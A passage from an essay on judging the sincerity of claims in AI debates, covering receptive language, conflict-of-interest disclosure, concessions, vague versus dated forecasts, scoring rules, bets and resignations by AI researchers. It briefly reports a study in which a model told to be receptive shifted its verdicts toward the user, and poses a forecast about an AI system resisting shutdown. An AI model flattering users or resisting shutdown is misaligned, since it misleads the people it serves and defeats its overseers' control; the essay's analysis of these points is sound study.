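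A later paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, gives the weights from an updated version of the program. Expressions of agreement and acknowledgement, such as "I agree" and "I understand", have weights of about 0.26 each. Hedges and phrases such as "I think" have weights less than a fifth as large. Negations such as "would not" lower the score, as do "just" and "only". Words that introduce reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", lower it very slightly. A writer therefore gets a lot of credit for saying "I see your point" but none for explaining what is wrong with it.

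A writer can score as highly receptive while giving up little of their own view. Minson's slides, *Why Won't You Listen to Me?!*, include a reply about policing that scored higher for receptiveness than 96 percent of the others. Its writer understands what the other person is saying, grants that there is "probably" some truth in it and agrees that "real problems exist". The writer also thinks that people can blow such things out of proportion and that attention sometimes goes to the wrong places. The concessions make this opinion more polite but don't change it.

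Yeomans and colleagues then taught people to write like this. According to Gino and colleagues, the training took five minutes. Participants answered an essay by someone they disagreed with, on subjects such as sexual assault at universities, while an untrained group answered in their usual style. The trained writers changed more readers' opinions. Readers also rated their judgement more highly and were keener to talk to them again.

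The training changed the wording, but the researchers haven't shown that it changed how anyone thought. They measured what people wrote and what readers made of it. Minson's slides provide openings to copy, such as "I agree with some of what you are saying", which a writer can use before deciding what she agrees with. The researchers are open about this. The later paper recommends changing behaviour "rather than internal states", and Minson told DailyGood that the purpose of receptive language is to "convince your counterpart that you are paying attention". Her reason is that listening happens inside a person's head, where others can't see it. People who listen carefully may need help showing it, because those who try to sound receptive without training tend to become polite and formal instead.

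Speakers are also poor judges of how receptive they seem. Minson paired 258 state and local government leaders with someone they disagreed with for a 20-minute online chat. The leaders' ratings of their own receptiveness had little relation to their partners' ratings. Yeomans and colleagues found that leaders also seemed better teammates and advisers if their partners and a computer scored them as receptive, but not if only the leaders themselves did.

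The later paper argues for a deeper change in the person on the receiving end. When one side hedged, for instance, the other might hedge more and also express more agreement. The researchers take this as a sign of engagement, since mimicry alone would reproduce only the hedges. This is reasonable, but the evidence is still a count of phrases, and a person who has learned that polite argument includes both hedges and "I agree" could produce both without thinking harder.

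Language models can now make a comment sound more receptive while almost always preserving its verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used a model to rewrite comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. All the original comments told the person that they were, and the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases. When 200 people compared a sample of originals with their rewrites, they rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the rewrites.

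Isley, Minson and colleagues see this as good news because it means people can disagree with others without driving them away. They are right that a token concession can be useful. Gino and colleagues report that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively were less likely to suffer personal attacks, and receptive writing could help arguments about AI in the same way. Receptive phrases are misleading when an audience takes them as evidence that the speaker is willing to change her mind.

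Isley and colleagues also found that telling a model to be more receptive can change its verdict as well as its tone. They compared a model's verdict when a user told the story of a quarrel as his own with its verdict on a neutral account of the same quarrel. A score of 0.5 meant that the framing made no difference, and a higher score meant that the model favoured the user. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When they had it reach a verdict first and then soften the wording, the score was 0.48. Nobody has shown that people do the same, but a panellist who sets out to be gracious could end up conceding a point without hearing any new evidence for it. Her concession would pass the deletion test without being a sign of careful thought.

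### Admitting a conflict of interest

The founder of an AI company might begin a talk by saying, "I make money from this technology, so treat what I say with caution." He is conceding that his critics have a reason to distrust him. Many listeners will trust him more for saying so, but an experiment with jars of coins suggests they should be careful.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had students play advisers and estimators. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, along with an adviser's suggestion, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in half of these cases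 a note under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

| How advisers earned money | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | Estimator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $0.82 | $5.25 |
| From high guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $5.14 |
| From high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $6.69 |

The jars held $18.16 on average. Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers inflated their private estimates. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more, although the suggestions had risen by $4.

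Students generally guessed too low in this task, so an inflated suggestion could be closer to the truth by accident. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four local houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed this incentive and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. Those who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000.

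Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount what they say, or because they feel entitled to once the audience has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in later studies. Either could apply to the founder. He may feel free to promise that AI will cure most diseases within ten years because he has told the audience to be cautious.

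Even a clear warning may not protect listeners. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or 50 percent too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high or too low, and others learned that it was random. It strongly influenced their answers either way. Someone who says "I'm biased, but I'd put the risk at 1 percent" may still pull the audience's estimates towards 1 percent.

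The advisers in the experiments didn't choose to disclose anything, so they couldn't earn trust by doing it. In a public debate, the founder can earn trust this way, which may make matters worse if he also exaggerates more. Cain mentions research in which managers who released bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least in the short term. But the founder will have to face the same public again, and journalists can check his claims.

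In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that laboratory results conflict, and that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI executive with shares in his company probably believes what he says about it, so it is harder to guess how far his judgement has shifted.

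The founder's disclosure fails the deletion test if he would have given the same talk without it. He could make it substantive by saying, "I have a stake in this, so I asked two people without one to estimate the risk, and I'm using their figure."

### Concessions by writers on AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor begin *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one of the best-known sceptical essays on AI catastrophe, by conceding that "to view AI as normal is not to understate its impact". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions, which in their view tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

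Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that AI will have a large impact matters to their policy advice. The outline of *AI as Normal Technology* makes resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks, which would make less sense if they expected AI to have little effect. Their argument against the separate-species picture, however, would be the same if they had left out the sentence conceding this. The concession also doesn't bear on their main dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect an enormous impact too but disagree with them about whether people could keep control of AI.

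The essay's second recommendation comes closer to that dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, which would have little point if their own view were certain to be right. This is their most important admission, although they don't phrase it as one.

People may never hear of the opening concession, because an essay's title is repeated more often than its first paragraph. The legal scholar who reviewed the essay on Jotwell admired the phrase "AI as Normal Technology" as worthy of a bumper sticker, and predicted that people would misinterpret it. But Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quoted the concession in its short notice recommending the essay, and compared AI to electricity.

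The reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, posted on LessWrong in 2026, makes a friendlier-sounding admission. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true, "myself included". This grants that the opposing view is attractive, which isn't a reason to believe it. The case against the essay would be just as strong without the words "myself included". They also help the author by suggesting that he or she reached an unwelcome conclusion despite that wish, while readers who agree with Narayanan and Kapoor may have given in to it.

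A commenter complained that the post seemed to repeat an earlier one by the blogger Scott Alexander. The author agreed that there was "tons of overlap" and claimed to have added only some different evidence and a few new points. The concession is small and doesn't concern the size of the risk, but it is substantive because it reduces what the author claims to have contributed.

When Soares urged people to speak bluntly about the danger, he admitted that the early praise he cited for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was filtered evidence. The admission keeps readers from giving the praise too much weight. It doesn't change his advice, so the concession is substantive only if it affects how confidently he gives that advice.

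### When conceding costs something

The deletion test shows whether a concession matters to a speaker's position, but not whether it was hard to make. Suppose Ruth has spent three years campaigning for a law that would require a licence for every large training run. She then tells her fellow campaigners that she no longer supports it because it would drive the work to countries with weaker rules. Some of her allies will feel betrayed. She also loses a policy she wanted, and the next time she proposes a law, an opponent can quote her and ask whether she will abandon that one too.

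Such a speech is stronger evidence about Ruth than the remark "that's a fair point" would be. But a speaker may lose less standing among her allies than she gains elsewhere. If Ruth loses 4 units among campaigners and gains 7 among people who enjoy stories of conversion, she gains 3 overall. Stone's study of the phrase "I used to be a skeptic" suggests that such stories can persuade people. A listener can ask who heard the speech, and whether Ruth has since built a career on criticising her former side.

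A speaker also gives up less by dropping a policy he had stopped caring about, or had asked for only to have something to trade. A campaigner who wants licences might first demand a total ban, then accept licences with feigned reluctance. That concession passes the deletion test, because crossing it out changes his recommendation. Only what he said before the negotiation began can show whether he ever wanted a ban.

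Dario Amodei's change of position between January and June 2026 is a better example. He conceded part of his critics' argument and changed his recommendation, calling for binding regulation. He may have given something up by doing so, since the rules would apply to Anthropic and the government could block its models. But the rules would also apply to its rivals, and a company that already spends heavily on safety might find them easier to meet.

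A concession can hurt a speaker later only if people remember it. Some of the researchers whom Nishi and colleagues followed avoided that harm by leaving their concessions out of the next version of the paper. A politician or commentator can do much the same by conceding a point on a small podcast and never mentioning it again.

Conceding a point can also do the speaker too much harm. If a sceptic says she can't completely rule out extinction, and a campaign group puts that sentence on a poster without the two paragraphs explaining why she thinks extinction very unlikely, other sceptics will learn to concede nothing. In Spence's model, a signal works only while people who have the quality it signals still gain by sending it. Audiences who want honest concessions therefore have some reason to object when their own side uses one against the person who made it.

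### Small concessions that are the right size

A speaker may sincerely grant a point and barely change her estimate, because a valid point can be weak evidence. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20 percent, and Omar shows her a study in which a method for monitoring AI systems worked slightly better than she expected. She thinks this result was 1.1 times as likely if catastrophe won't happen as if it will. Her odds of catastrophe were 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing them by 1.1 gives 0.227, which is a probability of 18.5 percent. If she says "Good point, though I'm still at about 20 percent", her answer is honest but rounded, and a bigger change would be an overreaction.

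Her recommendation may rightly stay the same too. The safety rule in the earlier example is worth having when the risk is above 10 percent, so she should support it at both 20 percent and 18.5 percent. If she had started at 10.5 percent, the same small piece of evidence would have lowered her estimate to about 9.6 percent, and she should have stopped recommending the rule. Whether a concession changes a recommendation thus depends partly on how close the speaker's estimate already was to the threshold.

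A listener therefore can't call Ruth's concession a performance just because it is small. In a single conversation, the best he can do is ask her how much the point moved her and why it didn't move her further. "A point or two, because the method was tested only on weak systems" is a good answer, and it gives Omar something to work on. Victor could invent a similar answer, but he would then have said which result ought to move him more.

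Small concessions should add up over several years. If Omar brings Ruth ten independent findings of the same strength, her odds should fall from 0.25 (a probability of 20 percent) to about 0.096 (just under 9 percent). If she has called each one a good point and is still at 20 percent, either she has also learned of about equally strong evidence pointing the other way, or she never lowered her estimate for any of the ten. If she has learned of such evidence, she should be able to name it.

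## Vague predictions, dated forecasts and bets

To judge whether Ruth's estimate has moved as it should over several years, a listener needs to know what she expected at the start. A prediction provides that. It looks harder to fake than a concession because events may show whether it was right, but a speaker can word it so that almost nothing would count against it.

Suppose Victor says that AI "could soon change warfare in ways nobody is ready for". If an AI-guided weapon kills the wrong people next year, he can repost the remark and say he saw it coming. If nothing like that happens, he wasn't wrong, because he only said "could", and few people will remember the remark anyway. Say he gives five such warnings on unrelated subjects, each with a 30 percent chance that something resembling it happens. The chance that at least one makes him look prophetic is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent.

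Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied how well experts forecast, said in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that high-status pundits have mastered "appearing to go out on a limb without actually going out on a limb". They describe a vivid scenario but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can score their predictions. He thought this was partly rational, since the world keeps surprising people and pundits need to stay credible with those who share their beliefs. In the experiments by Vullioud and colleagues, confident advisers won more followers but lost more trust when their advice proved bad. A dramatic but vague prediction may let a pundit attract followers without risking that loss of trust.

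### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

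Signatories of an open letter about AI could easily agree on its wording while disagreeing about the size of the risk. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent and Omar puts it at 1 percent. Both might sign a sentence calling it a serious possibility.

Later surveys suggest that Kent's colleagues weren't unusually careless. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* lists "could", "might" and "serious possibility" among the phrases whose meaning intelligence analysts and policy officials had no consensus on. The officials' most common reading of "serious possibility" was 70 percent, but only 55 percent of them gave a figure within ten percentage points of that. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that workshop participants who had to put a number on a "fair chance" gave answers from 15 to 75 percent.

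Kent drew up a table in which "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well", which suggest odds without stating any, a practice Kent called fudging. According to Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, the intelligence agencies eventually turned to numbers, after a delay caused by inertia and bad incentives.

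He did accept one kind of vagueness. If something important might happen and nobody can estimate the odds, he thought a writer should call it "possible" without qualifying the word. Someone who agrees with Geoffrey Hinton that nobody knows how to estimate the risk of extinction from AI could therefore call extinction "possible", but not "a distinct possibility", because "distinct" hints at odds she has said she can't give.

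### Making a warning checkable

An invented but typical warning runs, "Unless governments change course, powerful AI could soon slip out of human control." Its speaker can defend it whatever happens, because he can wait to see the outcome before deciding what he meant. "Soon" sets no date. "Slip out of human control" is undefined, so it might cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction or only a global takeover. "Could" is compatible with the event never happening. Dan Gardner and Tetlock write in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, in a line Stafforini quotes, that a forecaster who uses such words "could or might or may be saying almost anything". The speaker can also claim that governments did change course, since they are always changing something.

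Sceptics can make vague predictions just as easily. "The hype will eventually fade" has no date, and any bad week for technology shares will seem to confirm it.

A checkable version of the warning might read, "I think there's a 15 percent chance that, before 1 January 2030, an AI developer or a government confirms that an AI system kept running for at least thirty days after its developer tried to shut it down. Staged tests don't count. If reports conflict, a judge we've both chosen in advance will decide."

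This is narrower than what the speaker fears. A system might escape without anyone confirming it, or do terrible harm in some other way, so an uneventful 2029 wouldn't show that the fear was foolish. Nor would it show that 15 percent was wrong, because an event with a 15 percent chance usually doesn't happen. A listener needs many such forecasts from the same person to judge how reliable their percentages are.

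### Ninety percent of the code

Dario Amodei made a much more specific prediction than most when he said on 10 March 2025 that within three to six months the world would reach the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He gave a number and a deadline, but he didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. He added that a year from then AI "may" be writing practically all of it, a claim that is almost impossible to disprove because of the "may".

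Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published about seven months later, was the most careful early check. It charitably read the prediction as a claim about Anthropic alone. From public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. With single-use scripts included, the company's total was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50.

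Amodei had meanwhile told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research concluded that his first statement was wrong and that he hadn't clearly taken it back.

Others used different measures. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the prediction, its response treated the prediction as covering all code everywhere and gave it an F. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported one figure from an Anthropic spokesperson and another from a study of code on GitHub. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gave the most precise figure.

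| Code counted | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All code, autumn 2025 | About 40%, or 20–25% of code in production | Claude's estimates, in The Information |
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | About 29% | Study cited by Nolan |
| Merged code at Anthropic, autumn 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code across Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Spokesperson, in Nolan |
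| Merged code at Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's code including scripts and experiments | 90% or more | Its leaders' estimates, in Anthropic |

The chatbot's figures are weak evidence, and most of the other figures come from a company with an interest in the answer. Still, the prediction almost certainly failed for code in general, and probably failed for merged code at Anthropic. It may have come true at Anthropic if code is counted in the broadest way. Anthropic calls its figure of 80 percent conservative, partly because its system for attributing code misses some of the code Claude writes.

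In early 2026, in an interview published by Patel as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the prediction had come true "at least at some places". He also called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had mistaken it for a claim that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. The transcript supports him on that point, since in March 2025 he immediately added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. But he had now narrowed "the code" to the code at some companies, a limit that a listener in 2025 had no reason to expect.

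He was nevertheless right about the direction. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who thought the idea absurd did worse than he did. Redwood Research tried to measure how much his error should count against him. It assumed that he gave the prediction about a 65 percent chance of coming true within six months, leaving 35 percent for failure, which it thinks happened. A rival who gave failure 80 percent would have outscored him by log₂(80/35), or about 1.2 bits. One bit means having assigned twice the probability to what happened, and good forecasters regularly lose by modest margins like this one.

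The post objects more to Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than to the miss itself. Its author takes the danger seriously, and puts the chance that AI systems take over the world within ten years at about 20 percent. The author also worries that the criticism might teach company leaders to stop making specific predictions, and promises to make a point of praising those who make them. Without such praise, executives who watched this dispute might well choose vaguer predictions, such as "soon".

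### The wall

Exactly three years before Amodei's remark, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in Nautilus. Deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, trains large neural networks on data. The title has no hedge, but Marcus was more cautious in the text. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits", meaning that adding data and computing power might bring smaller gains, and was "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. He gave no date and no measure of progress.

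Marcus's 2022 essay opens by attacking a forecast that had a deadline. In 2016 Hinton said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. Marcus pointed out that not one radiologist had lost a job to it. The deadline made Hinton easier to fault, although Marcus checked whether radiologists had been replaced, not whether deep learning had outperformed them as Hinton forecast.

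Many people read only the title of Marcus's essay and made fun of it as systems improved. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman's "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic" and Yann LeCun's jibe that AI wasn't hitting a wall "or anything else either".

Marcus has graded the essay himself several times. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through about twenty of the essay's points and marked most of them "still true". Several, such as the remark that few fields have had more hype, were never predictions. He called the essay "right on the money" but said he would slightly soften the title. He acknowledged immense progress but said the essay had been about obstacles to general intelligence.

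By February 2025 Marcus was claiming vindication. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he said he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many leaps were still to come. He also admitted that his earlier essay hadn't anticipated how well a tool like Deep Research, which writes reports from online sources, might work. That admission is useful because readers can take it into account when deciding how much credit to give him.

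If the title meant that deep learning was about to stop improving, it was wrong. Anthropic cites tests in which its best model of March 2024 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes, and a model released two years later could complete tasks that take them twelve hours. The narrower claim, that scaling alone won't produce general intelligence, is still open. Marcus had already made that claim in the 2022 essay, where he wrote that there are "serious holes in the scaling argument" and recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules.

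It is hard to decide what "scaling alone" excludes. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, succeeded because it includes hand-built rules of the kind he had recommended for 25 years. In the interview with Patel, Amodei says that progress has followed a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that cleverness matters little compared with a few ingredients such as computing power, data and training time. Both men therefore see the same few years as confirming their old theories. They could settle more of the argument by agreeing beforehand on one task, one date and a list of permitted ingredients.

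### "AI 2027"

Titles can also mislead readers about the forecasts of people who expect AI to advance quickly. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control of them. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. Many readers took the title as the date the group expected.

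A forecaster's most likely year and her median year can differ a great deal. Suppose she gives a 10 percent chance that such systems arrive by the end of 2026, 20 percent that they arrive in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029 and less in each year after that. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives a 70 percent chance that the systems will not arrive by the end of 2027. If she calls her scenario "2027", she will get more attention than if she had named it after her median. If the systems have not arrived when 2028 begins, she can truthfully say that she never thought 2027 was more likely than not.

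The scenario itself, however, made many specific claims about what AI would be able to do by certain dates. In early 2026 the group checked those for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at roughly two thirds of the scenario's pace. No one could calculate such a figure for a vague prediction that AI will hit a wall. The group can use it to adjust their later dates, and critics can recalculate it.

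They were still grading their own work, which meant deciding which measures to include, how much weight to give each, and whether a loosely worded passage came true. If one measure is at 30 percent of the predicted pace and another is at 100 percent, the average is 65 percent, but leaving out one of them changes the result to 100 or 30 percent. A grader can make such choices in good faith and still favour those that make her own forecast look more accurate.

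The annual State of AI Report has the same weakness, since it has itself graded 69 of its 78 public predictions. But at least one of its rules works against it. A prediction that comes true after its one-year deadline still counts as a miss, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Under that rule, Amodei couldn't get full credit in 2026 for something he had predicted for 2025.

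### How to game a precise record

A forecaster whose predictions have dates, definitions and an independent judge can still choose easy questions. Suppose Victor picks twenty events of a kind that happens 95 percent of the time, such as an established AI company staying in business for another year. He gives each a 95 percent chance, nineteen of them happen, and he can advertise nineteen hits out of twenty.

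Forecasting tournaments usually do more than count hits. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Victor's nineteen hits each add 0.05², or 0.0025, and his miss adds 0.95², or 0.9025. The total is 0.95, which divided by twenty gives him a score of 0.0475.

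Victor's score of 0.0475 shows only that he knows the base rate. It looks very good next to the 0.25 he would get by answering 50 percent every time, but anyone who knew only that such events happen 95 percent of the time would have got the same score.

Ines answers the same twenty questions after studying the companies. She gives eighteen of them a 99 percent chance of surviving, and all eighteen survive. She gives 60 percent to two that look shaky, and one of those fails. Her score is (18 × 0.0001 + 0.16 + 0.36)/20, or about 0.026. The improvement on 0.0475 is evidence of skill, but weak evidence with twenty questions. A listener should therefore compare forecasters on the same questions, or compare each with what the base rate would have scored. The listener should also check the scale, because the tournaments described in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* added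 up the errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

Contests can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The Brier score is designed so that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, but someone who wants to win a contest may not care about her average. Suppose ten people all think an event has a 70 percent chance, and only the best score wins a prize, with ties broken by a random draw. If all of them say 70 percent, each has a one in ten chance of winning. If one says 100 percent instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so her chance of the prize rises to 70 percent, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30.

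Once everyone catches on and says 100 percent, they tie again, and each has a one in ten chance of winning. One of them can then do better by saying zero, which wins 30 percent of the time. The audience would see bold, clashing opinions, although all ten people believe the same thing.

In 2007, Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler analysed this incentive and found that competition pushes forecasters towards extreme probabilities when they care about beating each other as well as about their own scores. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen had reached a similar result in 2006 for winner-take-all contests, where forecasters exaggerate their differences from one another. They also considered forecasters who only want a reputation for being well informed. These forecasters have a reason to move towards the consensus if their audience expects honesty, but they give imprecise forecasts if it understands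 their motives.

In the public debate about AI, an unknown commentator has reason to pick a date nobody else has picked, because journalists will look for whoever named the right year and forget those who named a wrong one. An established professor has more to lose from a wrong forecast, so she may prefer to stay near her colleagues' forecasts or be vague.

### Bets

Bets discourage some of this exaggeration, because a person who claims more certainty than she has should expect to lose money. Bryan Caplan tried to bet a writer about Iran's nuclear progress and asked for odds of ten to one. Caplan (2015) then printed a letter from a reader who remembered Kent's table, where "almost certain" means 93 percent. At that level of confidence, risking $10 to win $1 earns an average of 23 cents (0.93 × $1 − 0.07 × $10). A person who says "almost certain" but refuses such a bet may have been exaggerating,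 although he may also dislike gambling or doubt that the other side will pay.

Betting on extinction is awkward because a pessimist who is right can't collect. To get around this, Caplan, the sceptic, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 up front in 2017. Under the bet, which is still running, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030.

The bet works like a loan that Yudkowsky must repay only if the world survives, so it is hard to infer his beliefs from the terms. Repaying double after thirteen years amounts to interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If he could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 percent above inflation, he would break even at a 35 percent chance of extinction by 2030. If other lenders would have charged him 6 percent, he should have taken the bet even if he saw no danger. Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to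 keep $200 aside for him despite expecting the world to end.

If Caplan wins, he will have shown only that extinction didn't come early. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent by 2040 can expect him to win and still be very worried.

Marcus made a bet that avoids some of these difficulties because it is about what AI systems can do. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks, including understanding a new film and writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. That deadline hasn't passed either.

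At these odds, Brundage would expect to break even if he thought the chance of eight successes was about 91 percent, so he has backed a very confident view. Marcus needs to think only that AI has more than a 9 percent chance of falling short. Accepting the bet therefore doesn't show that he is confident it will, and many enthusiasts would have taken his side at those odds. The two men also needed a panel of judges, since people can disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer.

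A stake of a given size is also a weaker test for richer people. Losing $20,000 would be painful for most researchers, but it is 0.02 percent of a founder's $100 million in shares. And a bet can attract publicity worth more than the stake. Suppose Victor bets $500 at even odds on a claim that he privately gives a 20 percent chance. His expected loss is $300. If announcing the bet brings him new subscribers worth $1,000, he can expect to come out $700 ahead while appearing to believe the claim enough to risk money on it. A bet meets Spence's condition for an informative signal only if people who don't believe their own claims would expect to lose more on the bet than they gain from the publicity.

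A listener can make this harder for Victor by asking him to name a probability and then letting an opponent choose which side to bet on. If he says 50 percent while believing 20, the opponent can bet against the claim at even odds, leaving Victor with the side he thinks will probably lose. But he can still afford to lose $500, which is much less than the salary a researcher gives up by resigning over AI risk.

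## Sacrifices and pledges

A researcher who resigns from an AI company over the danger of AI gives good evidence that she believes what she says, but much weaker evidence that she is right.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained in 2009 why such acts are convincing. People learn most of what they know from others, who may be lying, so it helps to watch what a speaker does. If a man says a mushroom is safe and then eats it, an onlooker can be fairly sure he means it, because he would be foolish to eat a mushroom he thought was poisonous. Henrich called acts like this *credibility-enhancing displays*. A person would lose something by performing one if the belief were false, so people who don't hold the belief tend to avoid them. Researchers have often used the idea to explain why religious practices that involve sacrifice survive. But martyrs have died for religions that contradict each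 other, so some of them must have been sincere but wrong.

The man with the mushroom also tests his claim, because the onlooker can see whether he is still well the next morning. A resignation doesn't test anything, because what happens to the researcher afterwards won't help her listeners judge whether people can control advanced AI.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that companies are on course to lose control of AI. He guesses that a researcher at one of them would have a 60 percent chance of believing this if it were true and a 40 percent chance if it were false. He also guesses that 10 percent of the researchers who believe it would resign and give it as their reason, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. When a researcher resigns and gives this reason, the chance that she believes her warning rises from 42 percent to 88 percent, but the chance that the warning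 is true rises only from 10 percent to about 13 percent. If she gave up so much that nobody could doubt her sincerity, it would rise to 14 percent. No sacrifice could raise it further, because any further increase would depend on how well people in her position can judge the danger.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024, the company was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although employees who refused could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was probably worth millions of dollars.

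In a LessWrong discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo guessed that the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that the family was giving up about $85 for every $15 it kept. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say and was a little scared of media attention.

His refusal is strong evidence that he cared about being able to speak. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous he thought AI was, since someone who objected only to the way OpenAI treated its staff might have refused too. He also wasn't completely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied.

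The threat to employees' shares soon became a scandal. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he hadn't known about it, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. Company documents that emerged later had his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreement, which meant Kokotajlo could keep the shares he had been prepared to lose.

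This doesn't make Kokotajlo's refusal less impressive, because it should be judged by how much he expected to lose when he made it. It would be less impressive if he had expected OpenAI to back down. One reader in the discussion doubted that a court would let the company take back vested shares, but Kokotajlo had already left by then.

simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work could repay some of the money, both to reward Kokotajlo and to encourage others to refuse. If funders promised to repay 90 percent of such losses, a refusal that would have cost an employee $2 million would cost her $200,000. More people would refuse, but each refusal would be weaker evidence of how much the person cared. The promise might still be worth making. What the public most needs from former employees is information about the company, and they can provide it just as well if somebody has covered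 their losses.

Another reader argued that people who sign such broad agreements with leading AI companies should probably not hold leadership positions in AI safety. If employers in the field agreed, refusing to sign would also help a person's career. The reader meant that Kokotajlo's future work would be worth more than the money, not that he had refused to sign to get a job.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

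Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, his shares would have vested two months later. He told her he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Nobody has published the value of the shares he gave up, but in November the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Someone who thought talk of extinction was just good advertising would have had a strong financial reason to stay until the shares vested.

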